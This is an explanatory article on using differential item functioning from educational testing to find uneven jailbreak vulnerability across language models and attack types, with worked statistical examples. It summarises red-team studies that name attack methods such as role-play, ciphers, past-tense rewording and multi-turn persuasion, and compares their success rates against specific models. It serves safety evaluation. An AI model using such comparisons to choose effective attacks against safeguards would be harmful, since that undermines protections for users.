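# Using differential item functioning to diagnose uneven jailbreak vulnerability across models

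## What does a jailbreak success rate leave out?

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is an input built to make a model comply with a request it was trained to refuse. Researchers and companies test each model by sending it many jailbreaks, and they usually report a single number, the share that work, called the attack success rate.

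An attack success rate does not show whether a group of related models is weak in general or weak to one kind of attack. Differential item functioning (DIF), a method from educational testing, can help answer that question. Testers developed it to find exam questions on which students of equal ability, but from different groups, perform differently. In this application, jailbreaks replace the exam questions and models replace the students.

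An overall success rate doesn't show whether a developer's models are vulnerable to jailbreaks in general or mainly to one kind. If they are vulnerable in general, they need better safety training overall. If jailbreaks succeed mainly when requests are framed as fiction, the developer can start by looking for a gap in the training on such requests. In *SoK*, a review of jailbreak research, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out that two attacks with similar success rates may exploit quite different vulnerabilities and so call for different defenses. They compared 28 earlier surveys, benchmarks and frameworks and found that 20 evaluated attacks by success rate alone.

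### Requests, attacks and judges

A jailbreak test starts from a base request, the harmful request before anyone applies an attack. The tester then transforms that request. Role-play attacks place it inside a fictional scene, encoding attacks rewrite it in a cipher or an unusual script, and multi-turn persuasion spreads it over a conversation that moves toward the harmful goal in small steps. These are attack categories, while the subject of the base request, such as fraud or weapons, is its harm category.

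A tester can combine any attack category with any harm category. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), from the industry consortium MLCommons, applies known attacks to 264 base requests, 24 for each of 11 harm categories. It excludes multi-turn attacks, so each test consists of one prompt and one response.

Researchers do not agree on how to categorize attacks. Xu and colleagues sort them into seven types, while the MLCommons taxonomy has eight categories divided into seventeen mechanisms. A finding that a model is "weak to role-play" therefore depends on which attacks the tester counted as role-play.

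A person, a program or another language model must then judge whether each response is safe. Xu and colleagues define this step as comparing the response with the base request and ignoring the transformed prompt, because the attack may have changed the wording too much for the original intent to be visible. Judges also use different standards, so the same responses can yield different success rates. Maple and colleagues point out that some studies count an attack as successful if the model merely does not refuse, others require a substantive attempt at an answer, and others require a response that fulfills the harmful purpose.

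Judges make mistakes too. Maple and colleagues checked their own judge, a group of language models, against human labels. It labeled 16.4% of the unsafe responses as safe and 37.9% of the safe ones as unsafe. Because of errors this large, they advise against treating their unsafe-response rates as precise estimates.

### Two models with the same rate

An item is a test case that applies a fixed attack to a base request under stated conditions. If a tester gives the same items to several models, the results fit in a table called a response matrix, with a row for each model and a column for each item. A safe response counts as 1 and an unsafe one as 0. A model's attack success rate is the share of zeros in its row.

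A small invented example uses four base requests, each paired once with a role-play attack and once with an encoding attack, which makes eight items.

| | Role-play: fraud | Role-play: weapons | Role-play: hate | Role-play: privacy | Encoding: fraud | Encoding: weapons | Encoding: hate | Encoding: privacy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 37.5% |
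| Model B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 37.5% |

Both models fail on three items out of eight. Model A fails only under role-play and model B only under encoding, and nobody could tell this from the last column. A breakdown by harm category would not help either, since each model fails once on fraud, once on weapons and once on privacy. (Eight items would prove very little about a real model. Three failures in four tries can easily be luck.)

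The rate also depends on the mix of items. Suppose the tester doubles the number of role-play items and neither model changes. Model A now fails on 6 of 12 items and model B on 3 of 12, so their rates become 50% and 25%, and model B looks twice as safe as model A.

A model may respond unsafely to a base request without any attack, and the plain success rate doesn't account for this. To correct for it, Maple and colleagues also sent each base request to eight models in its original form. The share of unsafe responses was 11.08% without attacks and 18.65% with them, and they report the difference, 7.57 percentage points, as the "Resilience Gap". The gap separates the effect of the attacks from ordinary unsafe behavior, but it is still one number per model, and models A and B could have identical gaps.

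Maple and colleagues also published success rates by attack category, averaged over all eight models. Role-play and template attacks had the highest rate, at 35.7%, while encoding and three other categories fell between 12.0% and 14.9%. MLCommons withheld the breakdown by model because it could not yet attach proper margins of error to such fine-grained results. That decision is defensible, but without the breakdown, readers can't tell whether role-play worked about equally well on all eight models or whether a few models account for most of the successes.

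Breaking the success rate down by model and attack category only partly solves the problem. If role-play attacks succeed half the time against one developer's models and a quarter of the time against everyone else's, the first developer's models may have a particular problem with role-play, or they may be less safe against every attack. To distinguish these possibilities, an analyst needs an estimate of each model's overall robustness and a scale on which a difference in one category is comparable with a difference in another.

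### Robustness, difficulty and discrimination

Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, provides such a scale. It assumes that each response depends on both the test-taker's ability and the properties of the item. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah et al., 2026) applies it to 192 language models and eight safety benchmarks. The models are the test-takers, the prompts are the items, and a safe response counts as a correct answer.

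The scale uses logits, the natural logarithm of the odds. If the chance of a safe response is p, its logit is ln(p / (1 − p)). A 50% chance has odds of 1 to 1 and a logit of 0. Chances of 73%, 88% and 95% have logits of about 1, 2 and 3. Each additional logit adds fewer percentage points as the chance approaches 100%, which fits the fact that a model already safe 95% of the time has only five points left to gain.

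The logistic function, written σ, converts logits back into probabilities: σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). With it, the two-parameter model that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used is

P(safe) = σ(a(θ − b)).

Here θ (theta) is the model's robustness, its overall tendency to respond safely, which stays the same across items. Each item has a difficulty, b, and a discrimination, a. Difficulty is the robustness at which a model has an even chance of responding safely, so a strong attack gives an item a high b. Discrimination is how sharply the item separates models whose robustness is just above its difficulty from those just below.

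A model with θ = 0 has a σ(1) = 73% chance of responding safely to a role-play item with b = −1 and a = 1. The chance is 50% for a model with θ = −1, whose robustness equals the item's difficulty, and σ(−1) = 27% for a model with θ = −2. If the item's discrimination were a = 2 instead, the three chances would be 88%, 50% and 12%, so the item would separate the most and least robust of these models much better. An item with a close to zero hardly distinguishes robust models from weak ones, which would happen if a judge's verdicts on that item were nearly random.

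Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that discrimination varied by roughly a factor of ten within each of their eight benchmarks, but an attack success rate gives every item the same weight. Unlike raw rates, robustness estimates also stay on a common scale when different models answer different subsets of the items. Adding easy items doesn't make a model look more robust, provided that the two-parameter model describes the responses well.

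That proviso fails for models A and B. If all eight items have the same discrimination, the formula assigns both models the same θ, since they have the same number of safe responses. A single measure of robustness, however carefully estimated, loses the same information as the attack success rate. The formula lacks a term for the particular combination of model and item.

### From exam questions to model families

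Educational testers faced this problem long before chatbots existed. Zieky (2003), in *A DIF Primer*, an introduction written for the testing organization ETS, explains that differential item functioning (DIF) occurs when people in different groups, with about the same knowledge and skill, perform substantially differently on a test question. The 2017 tutorial *Checking Equity* gives the example of a mathematics question that asks students to work out the tip for a waiter. A student who is still learning English may know how to calculate a percentage but know "tip" only as the end of an object. If English learners do worse on this question than native speakers with the same mathematical ability, the question has DIF because it measures vocabulary as well as arithmetic.

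The condition "with the same mathematical ability" is important because a group may score lower on a question simply because it has less of the ability that the question measures. Dorans and Holland (1992), in *DIF Detection and Description*, separate DIF from what testers call impact, a plain difference in performance between groups, and stress the need to "compare the comparable".

Two groups can differ in total score without DIF in any question, and DIF can occur when their total scores match, as two cases in *Checking Equity* show. On a 20-question test about homeostasis, the way a body keeps its internal conditions stable, men scored 12.70 on average and women 11.92. The difference was statistically significant, but three methods of analysis found no DIF in any question. The sample of 246 men and 405 women was smaller than the 500 per group recommended for the most demanding method,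 so the analysis could have missed a small effect. In the second case, a simulation, 1,000 men and 1,000 women had the same distribution of total scores, with a mean of 11.60, but two of the 20 questions worked differently for the two groups. All three methods found both questions, which a comparison of total scores would have missed.

For jailbreaks, the groups are model families, meaning models from one developer or one line of descent. This use of DIF is fairly new. In *Large language model psychometrics*, Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) reviewed work that applies psychological testing to language models and noted that researchers discussed DIF mainly in connection with using models to test people.

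The formula needs only one addition. Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, write DIF as an extra term for a particular group on a particular item. In logits, the chance of a safe response becomes

logit P(safe) = a(θ − b) + δ,

where δ (delta) is the family shift. It is zero for the reference group, the models that serve as the standard of comparison. A negative δ means that a family is less safe on the item than its overall robustness predicts.

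This example compares two invented model families, X and Y, with a reference group. All items have a = 1. The encoding items have difficulty −3 and the role-play items −1, so role-play is the stronger attack for all three groups. The percentages are chances of a safe response.

| | Encoding items | Role-play items |
|---|---|---|
| Reference group: θ = 0 | 95% | 73% |
| Family X: θ = −1, no family shift | 88% | 50% |
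| Family Y: θ = 0, δ = −1 on role-play | 95% | 50% |

Role-play attacks succeed half the time against both family X and family Y, so that success rate alone doesn't distinguish them. Family X is one logit less robust than the reference group against both encoding and role-play attacks, so it shows no DIF. Family Y is as robust as the reference group against encoding attacks but one logit less robust against role-play, which is DIF.

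Family X is one logit less resistant than the reference group to both encoding and role-play attacks. However, its attack success rate is 7 percentage points higher on encoding and 23 points higher on role-play, which misleadingly suggests a special weakness to role-play. The gap is larger on role-play only because the reference group's success rate there is closer to 50%, where a one-logit difference changes the percentage more.

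The example stipulates each family's robustness, but a real analysis has to estimate it from the same responses it uses to look for DIF. The table alone is also consistent with Y being a generally weak family that is unusually strong against encoding. Choosing between these two interpretations requires further assumptions about which items work the same way for all families.

### What a flag means

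Wallin and Huang treat a DIF flag as a sign of a discrepancy that calls for inspecting the item's content and purpose, and Zieky stresses that DIF is not the same as bias. An item can show DIF because the test takers are imperfectly matched. Zieky's example is a mathematics test with many algebra questions and a few on geometry. Students with equal total scores are well matched on algebra but perhaps not on geometry, so the geometry questions may show DIF even though nothing is wrong with them. A jailbreak test made up mostly of role-play items, with a few encoding items, would have the same problem.

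Sometimes groups really do differ on a question, and the question still belongs on the test. On a Czech medical school entrance test described in *Checking Equity*, women did better than equally able men on a question about childhood illnesses. Reviewers attributed this to women there spending more time with children. The faculty still considered the question fair because doctors need to know about childhood illnesses.

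Red-teamers, who attack models to find their weaknesses, are often in the same position as that faculty. An examiner who finds DIF usually worries that the question is defective, but a red-teamer's item may be sound and the DIF may reflect a real weakness in a model family, which is what the red-teamer wants to find. DIF alone does not establish this. For example, if a family seems unusually safe against encoding, its models may simply be unable to decode the request. Maple and colleagues raise this possibility about the low success rates of encoding attacks in their own test.

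A single item is also usually of little interest, since a developer wants to know about role-play in general, not about one role-play prompt. An analyst can therefore use one of several statistical procedures to test all the items in an attack category together, as an item bundle. The analyst tests whether, among models of equal overall robustness, one family fails more often on that category, which in the notation above means that the family's δ for the bundle is below zero.

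## How uneven is jailbreak vulnerability across models and attack types?

Published tests include real models that resemble the invented models A and B. Xu and colleagues ran 13 attacks against ten models. On average, the attacks succeeded 23.2% of the time against Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 23.6% against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. But GPTFuzzer, which varies ready-made jailbreak templates, succeeded on 64% of requests against Gemini and 1% against Claude. ReNeLLM, which hides the request inside an ordinary-looking task, succeeded on 27% against Gemini and 79.5% against Claude.

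Xu and colleagues applied each attack to 200 base requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and allowed multi-turn attacks up to 20 turns. GPT-4o was the main judge, a second model, LlamaGuard, checked its verdicts, and human reviewers settled disagreements. The ten models date from 2023 to 2025 and are all well behind current ones.

*TeleAI-Safety* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) provides a second large table. It used 342 base requests to test 15 attacks on nine closed models, which are available only through their developers' services, and 19 attacks on five open ones. The newest model was GPT-5, from August 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-3-mini both had an average attack success rate of 38%, but rewording the request in the past tense worked 87% of the time against Gemini and 28% against Grok. GPTFuzzer worked 4% of the time against Gemini and 61% against Grok.

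Some models are also much more uneven than others. Two of the open models in that study, DeepSeek-R1 and the older Vicuna-7B, had averages of 50% and 51%. Across the 19 attacks, success rates ranged from 38% to 72% against DeepSeek-R1 and from 11% to 78% against Vicuna. (The Vicuna figures are averages over 19 automated judges, which often disagreed.)

In *AILuminate Security*, an earlier version of the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark, Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025) tested more models but published less detail. They applied every attack to 1,200 base requests, ran the resulting prompts on 39 open models that ranked well on a public leaderboard in August 2025, and used a single language model to judge the responses. The attacks cut the average share of safe responses from 79.9% to 60.1%. The drop was within six percentage points of the average in 11 of the 12 harm categories, but the effect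 of individual attacks varied widely between models. All but one of the attacks cut at least one model's share of safe responses by more than 30 points, and all but one raised at least one model's share. Goel and colleagues did not name the models or the attacks, so readers can't tell whether the same few models account for the large drops.

### Newer models

Models from 2026 are still unevenly vulnerable to jailbreaks. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a study by the networking company Cisco, tested 15 closed models with 30,090 single prompts and 6,986 multi-turn attacks. Single prompts succeeded 18% of the time against Gemini 3 Pro and 64% against Amazon's Nova Lite. Multi-turn attacks reversed the order, succeeding 73% of the time against Gemini and 29% against Nova Lite.

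A reversal this large is better evidence of a specific weakness than a wide gap is. If a single robustness score determined every result, the more robust model would do better on every attack, easy or hard. Conley and Chang call the shifts between single-turn and multi-turn results the most consequential finding in their data, but they also report that, within each of five multi-turn strategies, success rates against the most and least vulnerable models differed by 80 to 89 percentage points. They conclude that developers should report results by strategy. The recommendation is sensible, but those gaps alone don't support it. Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off had high rates under all five strategies, and a generally weak model would produce a wide gap in each.

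Vulnerability can also change unevenly between two versions of the same model. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) counted an attack as successful if at least four of five judges ruled the response harmful. Across the two kinds of attack that all the tested models faced, the success rate was 2.7% against Claude Fable 5 and 8.2% against its successor, Fable 5.1, about three times as high. For one of the two, one-shot persuasion, the rate rose from 0.42% to 7.63%, about eighteen times as high. The increase was also larger in logits, at 3.0 for persuasion and 1.2 for the two kinds together. Fable 5.1 therefore seems less robust overall than Fable 5, with most of the decline in persuasion.

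The most robust models may fail too rarely to show any pattern. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, tested seven closed models in June and July 2026. They assembled 1,000 jailbreaks at random from 67 known techniques and called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five harm categories. They found 63 universal jailbreaks against Grok 4.5, 18 against Gemini 3.1 Pro and none against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Some techniques consistently raised the success rate against Grok and Gemini, while the effect of others depended on the model and the harm category. Timm and colleagues excluded attacks that adapt to the target's replies, which might still expose an uneven pattern in Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

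The model that looks most vulnerable to an attack can differ between tests. *aiXamine* (2026) gives safety scores out of 100 for three attacks. Claude 3.5 and Gemini 3 nearly tie overall, at 70.5 and 70.4, but on cipher attacks Claude scores 71.6 and Gemini 96.2. GPT-5 scores 96.8 on ciphers, so Claude 3.5 looks like the most vulnerable of the three to them. But Chen and colleagues found that cipher attacks succeeded 61% of the time against GPT-5 and only 5% against Claude 3.5. The two studies may have used different base requests, ciphers, judges or model versions. A model that is weak on one set of cipher items may therefore not be weak on another.

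### Removing the averages

It is hard to tell from a table of success rates which high numbers are surprising. A 40% rate may be remarkable for a robust model facing a weak attack, even though 60% may be normal for a weak model facing a strong one. Removing each model's average and each attack's average separates the two cases. The table from Xu and colleagues suits this calculation, despite the age of the models, because it covers many attacks and the number of requests behind each rate is known.

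The calculation has three steps.

1. Convert every rate to the logit of a safe response. A rate of 0% or 100% has an infinite logit, so add half a success and half a failure to every cell first. With s successful attacks out of 200, the logit is ln((200 − s + 0.5) / (s + 0.5)).
2. Average the logits for each model, for each attack and for the whole table.
3. Work out the expected logit for each cell, which is the model's average plus the attack's average minus the overall average. Subtract it from the actual logit.

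The third step subtracts the overall average because the model's average and the attack's average both already include it. The remainder is what is left and, like the family shift δ, is negative when a model is less safe than expected.

For example, the encoding attack CipherChat succeeded on 85 of 200 requests to Claude 3.7, so the logit is ln(115.5 / 85.5) = 0.30. Claude's average logit is 1.64, the attack's is 1.38 and the overall average is 0.48, so the expected logit is 1.64 + 1.38 − 0.48 = 2.54. That corresponds to an attack success rate of about 7%, compared with the actual rate of 42.5%. The remainder is 0.30 − 2.54 = −2.24.

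The next table gives the results for four of the ten models, but the averages come from all ten models and all 13 attacks. Each cell contains the attack success rate, followed by the remainder in logits.

| Attack | Attack's average logit | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash | o1-mini | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates (GPTFuzzer) | 0.06 | 1% (+3.2) | 64% (−1.8) | 9% (0.0) | 88.5% (−0.9) |
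| Hidden in another task (ReNeLLM) | −0.44 | 79.5% (−2.1) | 27% (+0.2) | 68.5% (−2.5) | 86.5% (−0.2) |
| Code completion (CodeAttacker) | −0.20 | 40% (−0.6) | 28% (−0.1) | 33% (−1.3) | 56% (+1.2) |
| Persuasion (PAP) | 0.13 | 15% (+0.4) | 33.5% (−0.7) | 10% (−0.1) | 63.5% (+0.5) |
| Request split into parts (DrAttack) | 1.51 | 2.5% (+0.9) | 3% (+0.7) | 2.5% (−0.1) | 49.5% (−0.3) |
| Encoding (CipherChat) | 1.38 | 42.5% (−2.2) | 15.5% (−0.9) | 0.5% (+1.3) | 40% (+0.2) |
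| Translation (Multijail) | 1.10 | 17% (−0.7) | 13% (−0.4) | 2% (+0.5) | 21% (+1.4) |
| Multi-turn (ActorBreaker) | −0.49 | 35.5% (−0.1) | 25% (+0.4) | 53% (−1.8) | 69.5% (+0.9) |
| Rewriting by another model (PAIR) | 0.02 | 14% (+0.6) | 54.5% (−1.4) | 16.5% (−0.6) | 54% (+1.0) |
| Learned strategies (AutoDAN-Turbo) | 0.48 | 18.5% (−0.2) | 11.5% (+0.3) | 19.5% (−1.3) | 55% (+0.5) |
| Reordered text (Flip) | 0.75 | 26.5% (−0.9) | 27.5% (−1.0) | 0% (+3.1) | 80.5% (−1.0) |
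| Many small edits (BON) | 1.80 | 4.5% (0.0) | 4% (+0.1) | 3.5% (−0.7) | 38% (−0.1) |
| Optimized wording (LLM-Adaptive) | 0.19 | 5% (+1.5) | 0% (+4.6) | 0% (+3.6) | 99% (−3.4) |
| **Model's average logit** | **0.48 overall** | **1.64** | **1.69** | **2.67** | **−0.72** |

In the multi-turn row, ActorBreaker succeeded 69.5% of the time against DeepSeek-V3 and 53% of the time against OpenAI's o1-mini, but only o1-mini was more vulnerable than expected. It is the most robust of the ten models, and its averages predict a success rate of about 15%. DeepSeek-V3 is weak against nearly every attack, and its averages predict about 85%.

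Claude and Gemini have almost the same average logit but quite different profiles. Claude is unexpectedly weak against encoding and requests hidden in another task, while Gemini is unexpectedly weak against templates and rewriting by another model. Under Flip, which reorders the text, both have a rate of about 27% and a remainder of about −1. An analyst comparing only these two models would miss that weakness because they share it.

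### Why the remainders are only a first picture

The averages depend on which attacks the tester included. Each model's remainders must add up to zero, so a very good result on one attack, such as Gemini's +4.6 on LLM-Adaptive, makes the model's other results look worse. If the analyst drops that attack from the table, every other remainder for Gemini rises by about 0.4, and its apparent weakness to persuasion shrinks from −0.7 to −0.3, even though its responses to persuasion are the same.

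That +4.6 also depends partly on the correction for zeros. None of the 200 attacks succeeded, which is compatible with a true success rate from zero to about 1.5%. Adding half a success gives a logit of 6.0, adding one success and one failure gives 5.3, and a true rate of 1.5% would give 4.2. Logits for cells with a few successes depend less on the correction but are still imprecise. If we treat the requests as a random sample, the 95% margin of error for Claude's logit is about ±0.3 under CipherChat, where 85 attacks succeeded, and about ±1.2 under GPTFuzzer, where two did.

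Attacks in the same category can also behave differently. Xu and colleagues class ReNeLLM, CodeAttacker, persuasion and DrAttack as "strategy-based". Claude's remainders on the four are −2.1, −0.6, +0.4 and +0.9, which average −0.3. A report by category would show a slight weakness and hide that Claude is very weak against ReNeLLM and fairly strong against DrAttack.

The base requests also matter. To test whether newer models had simply learned the HarmBench requests, Xu and colleagues repeated the 13 attacks with new base requests on every model except Gemini. Almost all the new rates are multiples of 2%, which suggests about 50 requests. The remainders below, for three of the clearest results, come from the same calculation, leaving Gemini out of both sets and assuming 50 requests for the second.

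| | HarmBench requests | New requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7, encoding (CipherChat) | −2.3 | −1.1 |
| Claude 3.7, hidden in another task (ReNeLLM) | −2.0 | +0.1 |
| o1-mini, multi-turn (ActorBreaker) | −1.8 | −1.2 |

Claude's weakness to encoding and o1-mini's weakness to multi-turn attacks shrink but persist. Claude's weakness to requests hidden in another task disappears, and its unusual strength against templates reverses, going from +3.0 to −1.0, a change much too large for sampling error. Some results for the other models are unstable too. GPTFuzzer's success rate against DeepSeek-V3 fell from 88.5% to 12%, and LLM-Adaptive's rate against Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Max rose from 0% to 74%. Familiarity with HarmBench could explain the second change but hardly the first, since DeepSeek-V3 resisted GPTFuzzer better on the requests it was less likely to have seen.

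Some of the original rates may not be reliable either. In a separate comparison on HarmBench, Xu and colleagues report different rates for Claude 3.7 on nine of the 13 attacks. For Flip, they report 5% instead of 26.5%. Using that figure in the table would change Claude's remainder from −0.9 to about +0.7, so the apparent weakness it shared with Gemini would become a strength.

The calculation is useful for choosing what to test next, but it isn't enough to diagnose a model. A DIF analysis needs the individual responses behind the rates so that it can compare equally robust models on the same request under the same attack, and estimate how much the requests within a category differ. It also needs several models from each family. The table has one Claude and one Gemini, so even a remainder that appeared again on new requests could be specific to one release rather than common to the developer's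 models.

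## How does a DIF analysis of jailbreak results work?

In a DIF analysis, an analyst chooses model families, matches their models on overall robustness, and compares how often the matched models respond safely to each item. The analyst then estimates the size of any difference, corrects for the number of comparisons, and inspects the flagged items.

Suppose that model family A has robustness θ = 1.5 and family B has θ = 0.5. A tester gives both families direct requests (no attack) and three kinds of attack. All items have discrimination a = 1, and family B has a family shift of δ = −1.2 on encoding attacks. The percentages are the chances of a safe response.

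| | Difficulty (b) | Family A | Family B | Gap in percentage points | Gap in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | −1.5 | 95% | 88% | 7 | 1.0 |
| Role-play | 0 | 82% | 62% | 20 | 1.0 |
| Encoding | 0.5 | 73% | 23% | 50 | 2.2 |
| Multi-turn | 1 | 62% | 38% | 24 | 1.0 |

On encoding, family A's logit is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.0 and family B's is 0.5 − 0.5 − 1.2 = −1.2, a gap of 2.2. The gaps on direct requests, role-play and multi-turn attacks are all 1.0 logits, the difference in overall robustness, even though the percentages make family B look weak to all three attacks. Only encoding shows DIF, and its size is 2.2 − 1.0 = 1.2 logits.

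If the four kinds of item are equally common, 22% of family A's responses and 47% of family B's are unsafe. Without the encoding shift, family B's share would still be 40%, so repairing that specific weakness would remove only about 7 of the 25 percentage points between the families.

### Choosing groups and matching models

Here family A is the reference group and family B is the focal group, the testers' term for the group under study. The analyst should choose the groups before looking at the results, because searching through many possible groupings will turn up some difference by chance.

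Grouping models by a single property may also be too coarse. Wallin and Huang give the example of a question that shows little DIF by gender or by language but works differently for multilingual girls. Similarly, a shift might exist only in one developer's reasoning models. When nobody knows which property matters, tree-based methods can search recorded properties, such as size or release date, for groups with different item parameters. Mixture models infer the groups from the responses alone. Wallin and Huang warn that these groups may not correspond to anything real, since a mixture can fit better merely because robustness does not follow a bell curve.

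Families A and B differ in average robustness, but each contains several models and their ranges overlap, so the analyst can compare family A's weaker models with family B's stronger ones. The simplest way to match models is by their number of safe responses, usually after removing items that a preliminary analysis flags, as Zieky describes for ETS.

That count contains all the information about robustness only if every item has the same discrimination. Discrimination varies widely within the safety benchmarks that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues studied, so two models with equal counts may not be equally robust. It is safer to match models on an estimate of θ that accounts for discrimination.

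### Comparing odds at equal robustness

The analyst sorts models into bands of similar robustness, compares the odds of a safe response within each band, and combines the comparisons. Nathan Mantel and William Haenszel published the underlying method in 1959 for studies of disease. Holland and Thayer (1986) discussed its use on test questions in *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure*.

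Suppose 80 models from each family receive one encoding item. The counts below follow the parameters of the four-category example and are rounded to whole models.

| Robustness band | A: safe | A: unsafe | B: safe | B: unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ about 0.5 | 10 | 10 | 14 | 46 |
| θ about 1.5 | 44 | 16 | 9 | 11 |

With n as the number of models in a band, the Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio is

α = Σ(A safe × B unsafe / n) / Σ(A unsafe × B safe / n).

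Each band has 80 models, so the top of the fraction is 10 × 46 / 80 + 44 × 11 / 80 = 11.8 and the bottom is 10 × 14 / 80 + 16 × 9 / 80 = 3.55, which gives a ratio of 3.32. Among equally robust models, the odds of a safe response are about 3.3 times as high in family A. The logarithm of 3.32 is 1.20, which is the size of the family shift. Without the bands, 54 of 80 models are safe in one family and 23 of 80 in the other, an odds ratio of 5.15, or 1.64 logits. This ratio is higher because more of family A's models are in the upper band.

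The accompanying test compares the number of safe responses in family A, which is 54, with the 45.75 expected if family made no difference. The chi-square statistic is 9.1. If there were no DIF, a result at least this extreme would occur about once in 400 tries.

Dorans and Holland describe a companion method, standardization, that measures DIF in percentage points. The analyst calculates the gap in each band, then averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of focal models in that band. By this measure, family B is 27 points less safe than equally robust models from family A, compared with 39 points before matching.

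### When the shift depends on robustness

The encoding shift in the example is uniform DIF because it is the same number of logits at every level of robustness. In non-uniform DIF, the shift varies with robustness, as it would if the encoding item had a difficulty of 0.5 for both families but a discrimination of 1 for family A and 0.4 for family B.

| Robustness | Family A | Family B |
|---|---|---|
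| θ = −1.5 | 12% | 31% |
| θ = 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| θ = 2.5 | 88% | 69% |

Family B is safer than family A among weak models but less safe among strong ones. This could happen if family B's weakest models cannot decode the request and so cannot comply with it. The Mantel–Haenszel method summarizes all bands in one odds ratio, so the opposite differences can cancel and the analyst may see no DIF. *Applying the Breslow-Day Test of Trend in Odds Ratio Heterogeneity* (Penfield, 2003) added a test of whether the odds ratio rises or falls from band to band. In simulations, the two tests together detected DIF well and limited false alarms in a variety of conditions.

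Logistic regression covers both kinds of DIF in one equation. With G = 0 for family A and G = 1 for family B,

logit P(safe) = β₀ + β₁θ + β₂G + β₃θG.

β₂ is the group term and β₃ the group-by-score term. For the original encoding item, β₂ is −1.2 and β₃ is 0. For the item in the last table, β₂ is 0.3 and β₃ is −0.6, so family B's shift is 0.3 − 0.6θ, which is zero at θ = 0.5 and grows in opposite directions on either side. The analyst fits the equation with and without a term and checks whether the term improves the fit by more than chance would. A clear improvement from β₃ indicates non-uniform DIF. If β₃ adds nothing, the analyst drops it and tests β₂ for uniform DIF.

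Logistic regression treats the matching score as an exact measure of robustness, although the score always contains some error. It also needs much more data to find non-uniform DIF than uniform DIF. Cichrová, Hladká and Martinková (2026), in *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning*, simulated 1,008 combinations of sample size, test length and type of DIF, 1,000 times each. In their simulations, logistic regression failed to flag 24% of the items with uniform DIF and 47% of those with non-uniform DIF.

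### Comparing item parameters

Another approach is to estimate the item parameters for each family and compare them. *Enhancing Psychometric Analysis with Interactive ShinyItemAnalysis Modules* (Martinková, Netík and Hladká, 2024) describes the usual procedure, which is to fit an item response model to each group separately and then rescale the results.

As the example shows, the analyst has to rescale because fitting each model family separately normally sets that family's average robustness to zero, which changes the difficulties.

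| | Direct request | Role-play | Encoding | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family A's scale | −3.0 | −1.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Family B's scale | −2.0 | −0.5 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| Difference | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| After subtracting 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 0 |

Lord's chi-square then tests whether the remaining difference is larger than chance would produce. For difficulty alone, it is the squared difference divided by the sum of the two squared standard errors. If both standard errors are 0.3, the result for encoding is 1.2² / (0.3² + 0.3²) = 8.0, well above 3.84, the usual limit for one parameter. To test difficulty and discrimination together, the analyst uses

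χ² = dᵀ(V_A + V_B)⁻¹d,

where d lists the two differences and V_A and V_B hold the variances and covariances of the estimates.

A mistake in rescaling affects every item. If the analyst subtracted the average difference, 1.3, instead of 1.0, encoding would appear to shift by only 0.9, and the other three kinds of item would each appear to shift by 0.3 in the opposite direction. Lord's test also requires enough models in each family to fit each family separately, but most families are small.

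A multiple-group likelihood-ratio test needs no separate fits. The analyst fits both families at once, keeps the parameters of the anchor items equal and lets the families differ in the average and spread of their robustness. The analyst does this twice, once with the encoding item's parameters equal for both families and once with them free to differ, and calculates

G² = 2(ln L_free − ln L_equal),

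where L is the likelihood, the probability of the observed responses under the fitted model. A large G² indicates DIF. The result depends on the choice of anchors and on the assumed shape of the curve that relates robustness to safety. Wallin and Huang cite earlier work in which Huang and two colleagues fitted a symmetric curve to items whose true curve was asymmetric and found DIF that did not exist.

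The remainders calculated from Xu and colleagues' table are a rough version of residual-based DIF detection, a third group of methods. In these methods, the analyst fits one statistical model to all groups and checks whether its errors differ by group. The shared model treats every item as free of DIF, so a strong shift on one item can distort the results for the others.

### How large is a large shift?

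ETS converts the Mantel–Haenszel result to its own scale by multiplying the logarithm of the odds ratio by −2.35. A negative value means that an item is harder for the focal group. Zieky gives the rules for sorting questions by the size of this number, ignoring its sign:

- Category A, little or no DIF: below 1.0, or not significantly different from zero.
- Category B, small to moderate DIF: everything between A and C.
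- Category C, the largest DIF: at least 1.5, and significantly greater than 1.0.

The ETS limits of 1.0 and 1.5 equal 0.43 and 0.64 logits. If the reference group has a 50% chance on an item, shifts of these sizes reduce the focal group's chance to 39% and 35%. Family B's encoding shift of 1.2 logits is 2.35 × 1.2 = 2.82 on the ETS scale, nearly twice the limit for large DIF, and would reduce a 50% chance to 23%.

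Even so, the encoding item only just qualifies for category C, which requires the lower end of the 95% interval to exceed 1.0. With the 160 models in the Mantel–Haenszel example, the interval around 2.82 runs from about 1.1 to 4.6. Zwick (2012), in *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures*, found that the category C rule often misses DIF even in large samples. With only a few dozen models, the absence of a C flag is therefore not good evidence that a family has no specific weakness.

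The limits are also conventions for exam questions. A fall in the safe-response rate from 99.9% to 99.8% is a shift of 0.69 logits, which counts as large, although it means only one more failure per thousand attempts. The extra failure might matter for a weapons request that an attacker can repeat thousands of times, but it would not for a mildly rude joke, so it makes sense to report the shift in both logits and percentage points.

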